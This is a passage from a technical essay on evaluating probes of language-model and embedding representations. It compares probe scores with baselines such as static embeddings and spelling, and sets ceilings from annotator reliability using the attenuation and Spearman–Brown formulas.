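| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Group-mean oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 | none |

The language models have a much higher R² than the static embeddings. The extra dimensions of their activations do not explain the gap, because reducing Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, the size of the static embeddings, lowers its R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to a name's tokens before the first layer gives an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6, no better than the static embeddings. Most of the gain must therefore come from processing in the model's layers.

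Part of what those layers do is work out which place or person a name refers to. An average of word vectors cannot do this, since the vector for "Paris" mixes every Paris in the training text. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to the article. These results are for the items that have an entity vector:

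| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors close most of the gap. They match Pythia's R² on coordinates, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. But predictors with equal R² can make different errors. Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the entity vectors, so it must also make some very large errors that lower its R².

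The entity vectors have an advantage in this comparison because they start from the correct entity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed word associations can support most of the decoding once the entity is known.

### How coarse sorting produces a high R²

The group-mean oracle almost matches the true coordinates because only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude lies within countries. For year of death, less than half a per cent of the variance lies within centuries.

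Suppose four people died in 1410, 1490, 1810 and 1890. A predictor that gives everyone the mean of their century (1450 or 1850) has an R² of 0.96. A predictor that swaps the two dates within each century, giving 1490, 1410, 1890 and 1810, still has an R² of 0.85. Neither predictor puts the deaths within a century in the right order.

The probe on Llama-2 gives a somewhat similar result. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards all ordering within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by true century in the same way raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. The probe's errors are therefore mostly in where it places each country or century and in the scatter around that placement, and its ordering within these groups contributes very little to R².

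The activations could still contain finer information, because ridge regression minimizes the total squared error, and fitting the small share of variance within countries reduces that error only slightly. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe on what remained had an R² of at most 0.01, as expected when so little variance lies within countries, but its within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. Removing what the static embeddings could still predict lowered the new probe's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer ordering in Llama-2 cannot be predicted linearly from the static embeddings.

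Random splits test a probe only on new places in countries that also appear in the training data. When Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, R² was negative for every representation. For Llama-2 it fell from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the entity vectors it was −0.03 and −0.68. Some of these tests are very hard for a linear probe, whatever the representation contains. Nearly all places at far-western longitudes are in the Americas, so a probe trained on the other continents has to extrapolate, and Llama-2's median longitude error there was 152 degrees. In Africa, which shares its range of longitudes with Europe, the error was 17 degrees, compared with 8 under a random split.

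Holding out whole periods gave the language models a clearer advantage. The R² for year of death was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors.

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding on held-out names cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations. He does not claim that language models lack such a model, and he leaves aside causal and behavioural evidence. The largest model he ran was Llama-2-7B, while the strongest published claims concern much larger models.

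### Sentences that avoid naming the emotion

Two of Barenholtz's other cases are closer to a study of annotated sentences. One concerns a published "pain axis", a direction in activation space that separates 100 sentences describing pain from 100 matched controls. Averaged static embeddings separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword baseline. The 25 language models in the original study reached 0.91 to 1.00, although each of their scores comes from the best of many layers. The static embeddings reached only 0.66 to 0.71 when separating pain from intense positive experiences, whereas the directions from the language models reportedly separated the two in every model.

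The other case uses short stories about twelve emotions. The writing instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that a successful probe would seem to have found the emotion itself. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. On topics absent from training, averaged static embeddings identified the emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. The static vectors of the emotions' names alone, without training stories, did so in 28 to 33 per cent.

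Banning a word doesn't remove the words that usually accompany it. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention arrest, debt and divorce. The effect appears in human writing as well as in generated stories. In a set of comments covering 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC of the static embeddings by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

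### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures a probe's score against a ceiling as well as a floor. Write T for the target, I for the full input and O for a restricted description of the input, such as its word counts. The floor and the ceiling are

ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance left in the target once O is known. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any could reach from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe with a score of R_H² recovers this share of it:

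U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²)

Suppose the labels have a variance of 10. Predicting them from sentence length leaves a variance of 5, so the floor is an R² of 0.50. Even the best prediction from the whole sentence leaves a variance of 2, because the annotator was not entirely consistent, so the ceiling is 0.80. A probe with a mean squared error of 4 has an R² of 0.60, which recovers one third of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling. If the experimenter used word counts instead of length and the floor rose to 0.58, the same probe would recover only 9 per cent.

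The ceiling matters because a score can fall when the data change and the representation does not. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. The input gave each study's estimate and its sampling variance, but not how much the true effects varied between studies, which the transformer had to infer. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies (on a log scale), and the floor used only the sampling variances. Since the data were simulated, Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly:

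| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted to noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The noisier studies contained less information about the hidden variation, which Garg calls weak identification. The probe's R² therefore fell by more than a third, although the probe still recovered about the same share of the headroom. Headroom can also disappear through weak target sensitivity, which means the target no longer depends much on the hidden quantity, so the floor rises towards the ceiling.

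Floors can differ just as much between datasets. On two gene-expression datasets, probes on the scGPT model had R² values of 0.81 and 0.57, with floors of 0.60 and 0.13 respectively. In both cases, the probe closed slightly more than half of the gap between the floor and a perfect R² of 1.

### Published probes against a floor from the text

Garg also computed floors for four published studies of language models. For places and dates, O consisted of counts of two- to four-character sequences in the name, so the floor measures how well spelling alone predicts the target. Nobody knows the true ceiling for these targets, so Garg set it to 1. The probe scores are the published ones for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B.

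| Target | Spelling floor | Probe R², 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

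The claim about world places passes this test, but the claim about New York City does not. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number, and a predictor that uses only their spelling does as well as the larger model's probe and better than the smaller model's.

The spelling baseline for world places is slightly higher than Barenholtz's best result for averaged static embeddings (0.59), although static embeddings draw on far more text. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Garg chose the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors, while Barenholtz used only ridge regression. Even so, an experimenter couldn't have known beforehand which baseline would be higher.

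Another of the four studies concerns Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and when, but does not compute flips. When each square is labelled black, white or empty, the floor has an accuracy of 0.80, a linear probe 0.74 and a nonlinear probe 0.89, which recovers 45 per cent of the headroom. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, the floor is 0.81 and a linear probe reaches 0.99. With these labels, a nonlinear probe gives no gain over the linear one, although the activations are the same.

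Probes that separate true from false statements can be compared with a baseline that uses only the wording. This baseline scores near chance on most datasets, but 0.97 to 0.99 on two datasets that compare numbers, whose labels follow from the wording. Transfer between datasets is a better test, because cues in the wording rarely carry over. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the baseline scored 0.49 and the published probes reached 0.97.

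The fourth study used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The main probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier using only the wording of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text is full of cues to that attribute. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

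U_H can make small differences look large when the floor is high. With a floor of 0.97 for education, a probe accuracy of 0.96 is only one point lower but gives a U_H of −0.24. A positive U_H is too high if the floor comes from an imperfect predictor, and too low if the ceiling is set to 1 when the true ceiling is lower. For annotated sentences the ceiling is usually below 1, and an experimenter can estimate it from repeated ratings.

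Fitting the floor and the probe separately can also understate what a representation adds. Suppose each has an R² of 0.50, but they predict different parts of the label, and one probe given both inputs has an R² of 0.70. The representation then adds 0.20, although U_H is zero. John Hewitt and colleagues proposed this joint comparison in 2021 and called it conditional probing. Garg divides its gain by the headroom to get a second version of the share. In the simulated studies, the two versions differed by at most 0.02.

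### Word counts in Arabic and English

A floor can also beat the probe outright. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, used 8,620 questions in seven languages, each labeled as a yes/no question or a content question (one that asks who, what or when, for example). They trained MLP probes on every layer of Glot500-m, a multilingual language model. Their floors were TF-IDF counts of the model's own tokens, with either logistic regression or XGBoost, a tree-based method that can use combinations of words. Accuracies are in per cent, and the probe's is for its best layer:

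| Language | Counts, logistic regression | Counts, XGBoost | Best MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9 | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| English | 83.6 | 80.9 | 97.3 |
| Finnish | 84.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 65.5 | 80.9 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| Korean | 66.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 77.2 | 97.3 |

Kokot and Poelman suggest that word counts outperform the probes in Arabic because the language marks yes/no questions with an unambiguous particle, so a predictor needs to find only one token. The probes use an average over all the tokens of a sentence, in which one token carries little weight, so the result isn't evidence that Glot500 loses the particle. A different pooling method might have closed the gap.

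In English the probe leads by 13.7 points. Kokot and Poelman point to inversion, as in "Is it raining?" and "It is raining", which contain the same words in a different order. This explanation is incomplete because both classes are questions, and words like "who" and "when" should help word counts separate them. The English floor may be low because the word-count predictors were poor. Russian also marks yes/no questions with a particle, yet the probe leads there by almost 11 points, so the presence of a marker does not predict which method will score higher.

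They also predicted numerical measures of sentence complexity, but those results are harder to compare because the main results give each method's error in the language where it did best, and that language often differs between methods. For the length of chains of subordinate clauses, for instance, ridge regression on word counts has an error of 0.015 in English, and the best probe has an error of 0.053 in Japanese.

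### Floors for a study of annotated sentences

Zhao compares the states-of-mind probes with TF-IDF on single words and word pairs, and concludes that this lexical baseline does not explain the result. But word counts are a weak baseline with 509 training sentences, because most words will occur in only a few of them. Zhao also wrote the sentences to rely little on explicit emotion words, but static embeddings can do well even when the text never names the emotion, as the emotion stories show.

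A study of this kind should report at least these floors:

- the mean score and the largest class
- sentence length, in words and in characters
- TF-IDF on words, word pairs and character sequences
- averaged static embeddings
- the same network with random weights, averaged over several initializations

Each simpler predictor used as a floor needs the same splits as the probe and a penalty tuned on the training data, since poor tuning would exaggerate the probe's advantage. Using the same splits also allows a corrected confidence interval for the difference between their scores. The choice of floor could matter a great deal. The current version of Zhao's paper gives a ridge R² of 0.79 for the bge model. If the ceiling were 0.90, this score would cover 63 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling with a floor of 0.60, but only 27 per cent with a floor of 0.75.

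The experimenter should fit both a ridge probe and an MLP to the static embeddings. If the MLP's R² is 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the ridge probe's there too, a similar gain on the language model's representation may not reflect anything the language model computes.

The tiers also allow a comparison with a group-mean oracle, which predicts each sentence's score as the mean of its tier. Its R² would be about 0.98 if the seven tiers were equally common and the scores in each were spread evenly over the range of the related paper's examples. Sorting sentences into tiers would therefore be more than enough for an R² of 0.79. To show that a probe also distinguishes sentences within a tier, the study would have to subtract the tier means from the predicted and annotated scores and report the correlation between the remainders.

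## Annotation noise and the highest score a probe can reach

The comparison of Zhao's R² of 0.79 with two possible floors assumed a ceiling of 0.90. Experimenters can estimate the real ceiling by having several people label the same examples or one person label them twice.

### Why the ceiling is higher for correlation than for R²

Write each label as

y = t + e

where t is the true value and e is the annotator's error. Suppose the errors average zero and are independent of the true values and of the text. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from the true values:

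rel = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

A probe's error against a label is (t − ŷ) + e. On a test sentence, e is unrelated to both t and the prediction, so the expected squared error is E(t − ŷ)² + Var(e). Putting this into the definition of R² gives

1 − (E(t − ŷ)² + Var(e)) / (Var(t) + Var(e)) = rel × (1 − E(t − ŷ)² / Var(t))

The expected R² against noisy labels is the labels' reliability times the probe's R² against the true values, so a perfect probe has an expected R² equal to the reliability.

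For example, if the true values have a variance of 8 and the errors a variance of 2, the reliability is 0.80. A probe whose mean squared error against the true values is 1.6 has an R² of 0.80. Its mean squared error against the labels is 3.6 and the labels have a variance of 10, so its R² against the labels is 0.64.

Correlations fall less. Annotation errors do not change the covariance between predictions and labels, but they increase the labels' standard deviation by a factor of 1/√rel. So

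r(ŷ, y) = √rel × r(ŷ, t)

Psychologists call this effect attenuation. With a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling is 0.80 for R² and 0.89 for correlation.

A score's percentage of the ceiling depends on whether a study reports R² or correlation. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments of whether two voice recordings came from the same speaker. For each pair of recordings, they compared the share of "same" answers with the similarity of the two recordings in eleven speech models. The reliability of these shares was 0.705, which they correctly used as the ceiling on R². The best model had an R² of 0.430, or 61 per cent of the ceiling. The same model's correlation was 0.656, or 78 per cent of the corresponding ceiling of 0.84.

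Some papers confuse the two ceilings. An appendix to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states the square-root rule correctly, then gives the reliability itself as the upper bound on correlation. Taken literally, this bound would be 0.81 for labels with a reliability of 0.81, when it should be 0.90, so a model's correlation of 0.85 would wrongly seem impossible.

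### Estimating reliability from several raters

Nobody observes the true values, but two raters' labels for the same sentence reflect the same true value. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their labels equals the reliability of one rater's labels.

Averaging the labels of k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance of the true values unchanged. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

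rel_k = k × rel₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × rel₁)

A reliability of 0.50 for one rater becomes 0.75 for the average of three.

The split-half method randomly divides each example's raters into two groups, averages the ratings within each group, and correlates the two averages across examples. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this 2,000 times with 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked. The average correlation was 0.356. This is the reliability of half the raters, so the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives 0.525 for all of them. The ceiling on a classifier's correlation with the average ratings is the square root of 0.525, or 0.72 (the paper prints 0.737). The paper's classifier reached 0.262, a little over a third of either figure.

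They put the reliability of a single rating at only 0.138. The next table applies the formula to that value and to a reliability of 0.50:

| Raters | R² ceiling, one rater at 0.50 | Correlation ceiling | R² ceiling, one rater at 0.138 | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

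The intraclass correlation uses variances instead of split halves. Let B be the variance of the average ratings across examples, and W the typical variance of the ratings within an example. B includes an error variance of W/k, so the reliability of the averages is

(B − W/k) / B

Statisticians write this version as ICC(1,k). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the same subtraction as an alternative to split halves for repeated brain recordings. The subtraction needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of raters for each example, so it works on published ratings that omit the individual answers.

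Suppose two raters give four sentences the scores (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) and (7, 9). The averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so their variance B is 6.67, and the variance within each sentence, W, is 2. The intraclass correlation gives a reliability of 0.85 for the average of both raters and 0.74 for a single rater. The ordinary correlation between the raters is 1, because the second always scores two points higher, but the intraclass correlation counts this constant difference as error. That is right if different people label different sentences, since the difference then adds noise to the labels, but too strict if the same two people label every sentence, since the difference then shifts all the averages by the same amount.

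In other cases the methods agree well. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how people and language models describe abstract concepts, reports a reliability of 0.916 from the intraclass correlation and 0.909 from 1,000 random half-splits. In *SCRIBE* (2026), Kolling, Moussa and colleagues asked 921 people how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to concepts. For concepts without context, the reliability was 0.40 for one rater and 0.84 for the average of eight, which matches the value the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the single-rater figure.

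Reliability depends on the examples as well as the people who rate them. In Tang and Groh's data, pairs of different recordings of the same speaker have about 40 judgments each and a reliability of 0.87. Pairs with a cloned voice of the same speaker have ten judgments each and a reliability of 0.58. The number of judgments accounts for most of this difference, since by the formula a reliability of 0.87 with 40 judgments would fall to about 0.63 with ten. But pairs taken from a single recording have a reliability of only 0.59, despite having about 37 judgments each. Nearly all listeners answered "same" for these pairs, so the true values hardly vary and random error makes up more of the variance. An experimenter should therefore estimate the ceiling on the same kind of examples that the probe is tested on.

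### The ceiling for classes

When a probe predicts classes, its maximum accuracy depends on how often the annotated class is the true one. If annotation errors move 20 per cent of the labels at random to another class, a probe that always predicts the true class has an accuracy of 0.80, because it matches only the labels that were not moved.

A probe that finds the true tier 90 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 0.72. It matches a correct label in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cases. It also matches a wrong label when both are wrong in the same way, but this adds only 0.1 × 0.2 × 1/6, or 0.3 per cent. For K classes, a share m of moved labels and a true accuracy a, the measured accuracy is

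a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m/(K − 1)

Two annotators who each make such errors agree on 65 per cent of the sentences. This agreement is lower than the ceiling, because a perfect probe scores 0.80 against either annotator. The ceiling is close to the square root of the agreement, much as it is for correlation. Scoring the probe against a majority vote of three annotators, with ties broken at random, raises the ceiling to 0.92.

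Real annotation errors are rarely spread evenly over the other classes. If annotators would label a borderline sentence Activation 60 per cent of the time and Growth 40 per cent, no probe's expected accuracy on such sentences can exceed 0.60. The highest expected accuracy on the whole dataset is the average, over all sentences, of the probability of each sentence's most likely label.

The ceiling for R² on the tier numbers also depends on how far annotation errors move a label. With seven equally common tiers, a probe that always predicts the true tier has an R² of 0.95 if every moved label goes to a neighbouring tier, but 0.53 if moved labels can go to any other tier.

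### A probe above the human ceiling

Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used ridge probes on sentence embeddings to predict how many propositions a sentence contains. A proposition is a minimal, self-contained statement. Three annotators had divided each of 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions, and the dataset marks one of the three versions as the reference. The probes trained on 5,062 sentences, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation within them, and predicted the reference counts of 539 test sentences. As the ceiling, the study used the rank correlation between pairs of annotators:

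| Predictor | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 1.36 |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B | 0.789 | 1.48 |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.768 | 1.53 |
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | not comparable |
| One annotator against another | 0.735 | 2.03 |

All three probes exceed this ceiling, as does a simple count of tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the probe matches but does not exceed human consensus, because the difference is 0.032 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.012 to 0.073). They present this as a result for MiniLM, but it fits the smaller Qwen3 model. MiniLM's lead is 0.092, and its confidence interval does not overlap with the annotators'.

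A probe can exceed the agreement between annotators because comparing it with one annotator involves only one set of annotation errors, not two. If 0.735 is the reliability of a single annotator's counts, the attenuation formula gives a ceiling on correlation of √0.735, or 0.86. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but by this estimate all three probes fall below the ceiling, with MiniLM at 96 per cent of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reference is also cleaner than a typical annotation, which would raise the ceiling further.

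The token count reaches 94 per cent of the same ceiling, so a score near the ceiling is not evidence that the embeddings contain more than sentence length. The correlation after removing the effect of length is better evidence, and it is 0.49 for MiniLM and about zero for the token count. The ceiling of 0.86 does not apply to that correlation, because sentences of equal length have more similar true counts and annotation errors therefore probably make up more of the remaining variance.

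Agreement with other people is still a useful benchmark for how well a typical person would do. In Tang and Groh's study, the average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73 per cent of the pairs, and the best model agreed with the majority on 79 per cent. The model did better than 72 per cent of individual listeners, although its R² was only 61 per cent of the ceiling.

### A shortfall that rater noise does not explain

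A low score on noisy labels can also reflect a real failure of the predictor. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) prompted vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to rate the emotions that images evoke. It trained no probes on the models' activations. The study compared each model's average rating with the average human rating for 480 AI-generated images and 692 photographs, most of them rated by 50 to 70 people. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation with human ratings.

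As the ceiling, the study used the correlation between two halves of the raters. This is too low, because it is the reliability of only half the raters and it lacks the square root. The third column below applies both corrections:

| Rating | Correlation between halves | Corrected ceiling | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust, generated images | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Disgust, photographs | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
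| Arousal, generated images | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Arousal, photographs | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The correction hardly changes the ceiling for disgust, but it raises the ceiling for arousal, where the raters agreed less. Nowicki and colleagues report that the model reached 56 per cent of the ceiling for arousal on the generated images and 68 per cent on the photographs. With the corrected ceilings, these figures fall to 43 and 61 per cent, which strengthens their conclusion that rater noise cannot explain the whole shortfall.

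The size of the shortfall depends partly on the model. On the generated images, the small model InternVL 3.5 8B had a correlation of 0.56 for arousal, well above Gemini 3 Flash's but still far below 0.90.

The ceiling does not explain why the models fall short. Nowicki and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context that a picture may lack, and note that the term can refer to bodily activation, alertness or a feeling of energy. The models may have applied a different sense of the word than the raters did. A probe trained on the ratings could learn the raters' sense, so the result is weak evidence about whether arousal can be decoded from the models' activations.

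### Stable habits and different readings

So far, we have assumed that annotation errors are unrelated to the text. But an annotator may consistently give higher scores to sentences about family, or lower scores to sentences with the word "never". This habit lowers agreement with annotators who don't share it, but a probe trained on that annotator's labels can learn it.

Suppose each annotator's labels have a variance of 10, of which 7 comes from the true values, 2 from the annotator's own habits and 1 from random error. The correlation between two annotators' labels is then 0.70. A probe that learns both the true values and one annotator's habits can reach an R² of 0.90 on that annotator's labels. Agreement between annotators is therefore not a strict upper limit on the probe's R² when one person provides all the labels, as in Zhao's study.

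In that case, the right ceiling is the annotator's consistency with themselves. An experimenter can estimate it by asking the annotator to relabel some sentences after a few weeks, without seeing the first labels. In the example, the correlation between the two rounds would be 0.90, which is the ceiling on R². With 100 sentences and a true correlation of about 0.85, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. The estimate would be too high if the annotator remembered any of the first labels.

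A probe's score also limits how noisy the labels can be. The bge model's R² of 0.81 in the earlier version of Zhao's paper implies that the ceiling for those labels is at least about 0.81, apart from sampling error. Only a second annotator could help separate state of mind from the first annotator's habits, and even two may share a habit. Parkinson and colleagues make the related point that the ceiling for their street images applies to agreement with the population that provided the ratings, not with a universal observer.

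Disagreement may also reflect real differences in how people read the same text. "I finally let it go" can express relief or resignation. If half the annotators score it 3 and the other half −3, the average is 0, which matches neither reading. Under the noise model, 0 is the best estimate of the true value and both readings are errors.

Kolling and colleagues placed each concept in two sentences, one written to weaken its link with a property and one written to strengthen it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating was 2.67 in the weakening context and 4.23 in the strengthening one. People who imagine different contexts for an isolated phrase could therefore disagree without making a mistake. This was probably not the main source of disagreement in their data, because single-rater reliability was higher without context (0.40) than with it (0.27 and 0.24).

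If raters differ systematically, information about them should help predict those differences. Nowicki and colleagues tested this by adding each rater's age, gender, country and initial emotional state to the prompt. The effects were small and inconsistent overall, but both tested models' arousal ratings moved closer to the human ones, by 0.34 standard deviations for Gemma 3 27B and 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe the test as an exploratory pilot, so the result is only a hint that some of the disagreement about arousal is systematic.

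### Noise in the training labels

The formula rel × R² accounts only for noise in the test labels. Noise in the training labels makes the probe itself worse, so it lowers R² even against the true values. Dividing a measured R² by the reliability therefore corrects only for the test-label noise.

The second effect is easy to calculate for an unpenalized linear probe. If the probe has p weights and trains on n sentences, label noise with variance σ² adds an average of σ²p/n to its squared error against the true values of those sentences. The increase is usually larger on new sentences.

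In the earlier example, the true variance is 8, the noise variance is 2, and a probe trained on clean labels would have a squared error of 1.6. With 509 training sentences and 50 weights, training noise adds 0.2 to the squared error, and the R² against noisy test labels falls from 0.64 to 0.62. With 250 weights, it adds 1.0 and the R² falls to 0.54, because a probe with more weights can fit more of the noise. A ridge penalty reduces this added error by limiting the effective number of parameters.

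No equally simple formula exists for MLP probes, but there is reason to expect noisy training labels to harm them more if they are weakly regularized. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the standard MLP learned arbitrary tags much better than the linear probe did, and random annotation errors are also arbitrary. An experimenter can test this by adding noise to only the training labels and comparing how much each probe's score falls.

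Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, also include an MLP probe's variation between seeds in the ceiling. They trained MLP probes with two hidden layers on frozen image representations to predict how authentic 1,367 images looked to 25 people. For each type of representation, they trained ten probes with different seeds and used the average correlation between the probes' predictions as the reliability of the model. The adjusted ceiling on correlation is

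√(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the model)

With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.90, for example, the ceiling falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Both figures under the root must be reliabilities. The human ceiling of 0.90 is already the square root of the ratings' reliability of 0.81, so using it instead would make the adjusted ceiling too high. The adjusted ceiling applies only to a single trained probe. Averaging predictions over many seeds removes most of the variation, so the ceiling set by the labels alone is the better standard for judging what a representation contains.

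## Explaining a small gain from a nonlinear probe

In Zhao's study, an MLP probe predicts the states-of-mind score slightly better than ridge regression does from all five representations. On the tiers, it has no clear advantage over logistic regression for most of them. These are averages over 20 random splits, from the current version of the paper:

| Representation | Ridge R² | MLP R² | Gain | Logistic accuracy | MLP accuracy | Gain |
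|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.791 | 0.820 | 0.029 | 0.729 | 0.727 | −0.002 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.013 | 0.718 | 0.713 | −0.005 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.018 | 0.664 | 0.647 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.758 | 0.785 | 0.027 | 0.723 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, layer 24 | 0.781 | 0.822 | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.074 |

The average gain in R² on the score is 0.026. For bge, the typical error falls from 1.33 to 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

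Zhao offers two possible explanations for the gain. Some of the variation in the score may not lie along a single direction, or the MLP "may partially compensate for annotation noise or boundary ambiguity". Later in the paper, Zhao takes the gain as a sign that the structure behind the score is not purely one-dimensional.

"Annotation noise explains it" could mean that noise produced the difference between the two probes' scores, or that noise accounts for the error both probes still make. These claims need different tests, and either can be true without the other.

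### Random noise shrinks a gain

If the annotator's errors are random and unrelated to the text, each probe's expected R² is its R² against the true values times the reliability of the labels (the attenuation formula). The difference between the two probes shrinks by the same factor. With a reliability of 0.6, a true gain of 0.10 shows up as 0.06 on average, and a true gain of zero stays at zero.

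For example, let x be a coordinate with a standard normal distribution, and let the true value be

t = x + 0.3(x² − 1)

The variance of t is 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 1.18, of which the linear part contributes 1. The best linear probe therefore has an R² of 1/1.18, or 0.85, and a probe that can compute the square has an R² of 1.00. At a reliability of 0.6, these figures fall to 0.51 and 0.60, so the gain falls from 0.15 to 0.09.

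The errors can be larger for some sentences than for others. If the annotator hesitates most at the borders between tiers but errs upwards as often as downwards, a sentence's average label is still its true value. No probe can predict the direction of a random error, so an MLP can't compensate for it.

Noise in the training labels usually reduces the gain further, because a more flexible probe fits more of it. Suppose the labels have a variance of 10, of which 2 is noise, and the probes train on 509 sentences. If the nonlinear probe is a linear regression with 100 additional features, such as squares and products, and no penalty, those features add about 2 × 100/509 = 0.39 to its squared error. This lowers its R² by about 0.04, which is enough to cancel most gains of the size in Zhao's table.

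In a small sample, noise can still produce an apparent gain. With 20 splits at 80/20, bge's gain of 0.029 passes the corrected t-test at the 5 per cent level only if its standard deviation over splits is below 0.025. Zhao's tables give averages but no standard deviations, so they don't show whether it passes. The gain is positive for all five representations, but these results are not independent, because every probe was scored on the same 636 labels. A chance pattern in those labels could favour the MLP on several representations at once.

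### Annotators' habits and bent scales

An annotator's errors can also depend on the text. Suppose the true values have a variance of 7 and are linearly decodable. The annotator gives lower scores to sentences that combine the word "never" with a mention of family. This habit adds a variance of 1, and random error adds 2. If a linear probe cannot capture any of the habit but an MLP can learn it fully, the highest R² is 0.70 for the linear probe and 0.80 for the MLP. The gain of 0.10 would appear again on new sentences labeled by the same person, but it comes from predicting the annotator's habit rather than states of mind.

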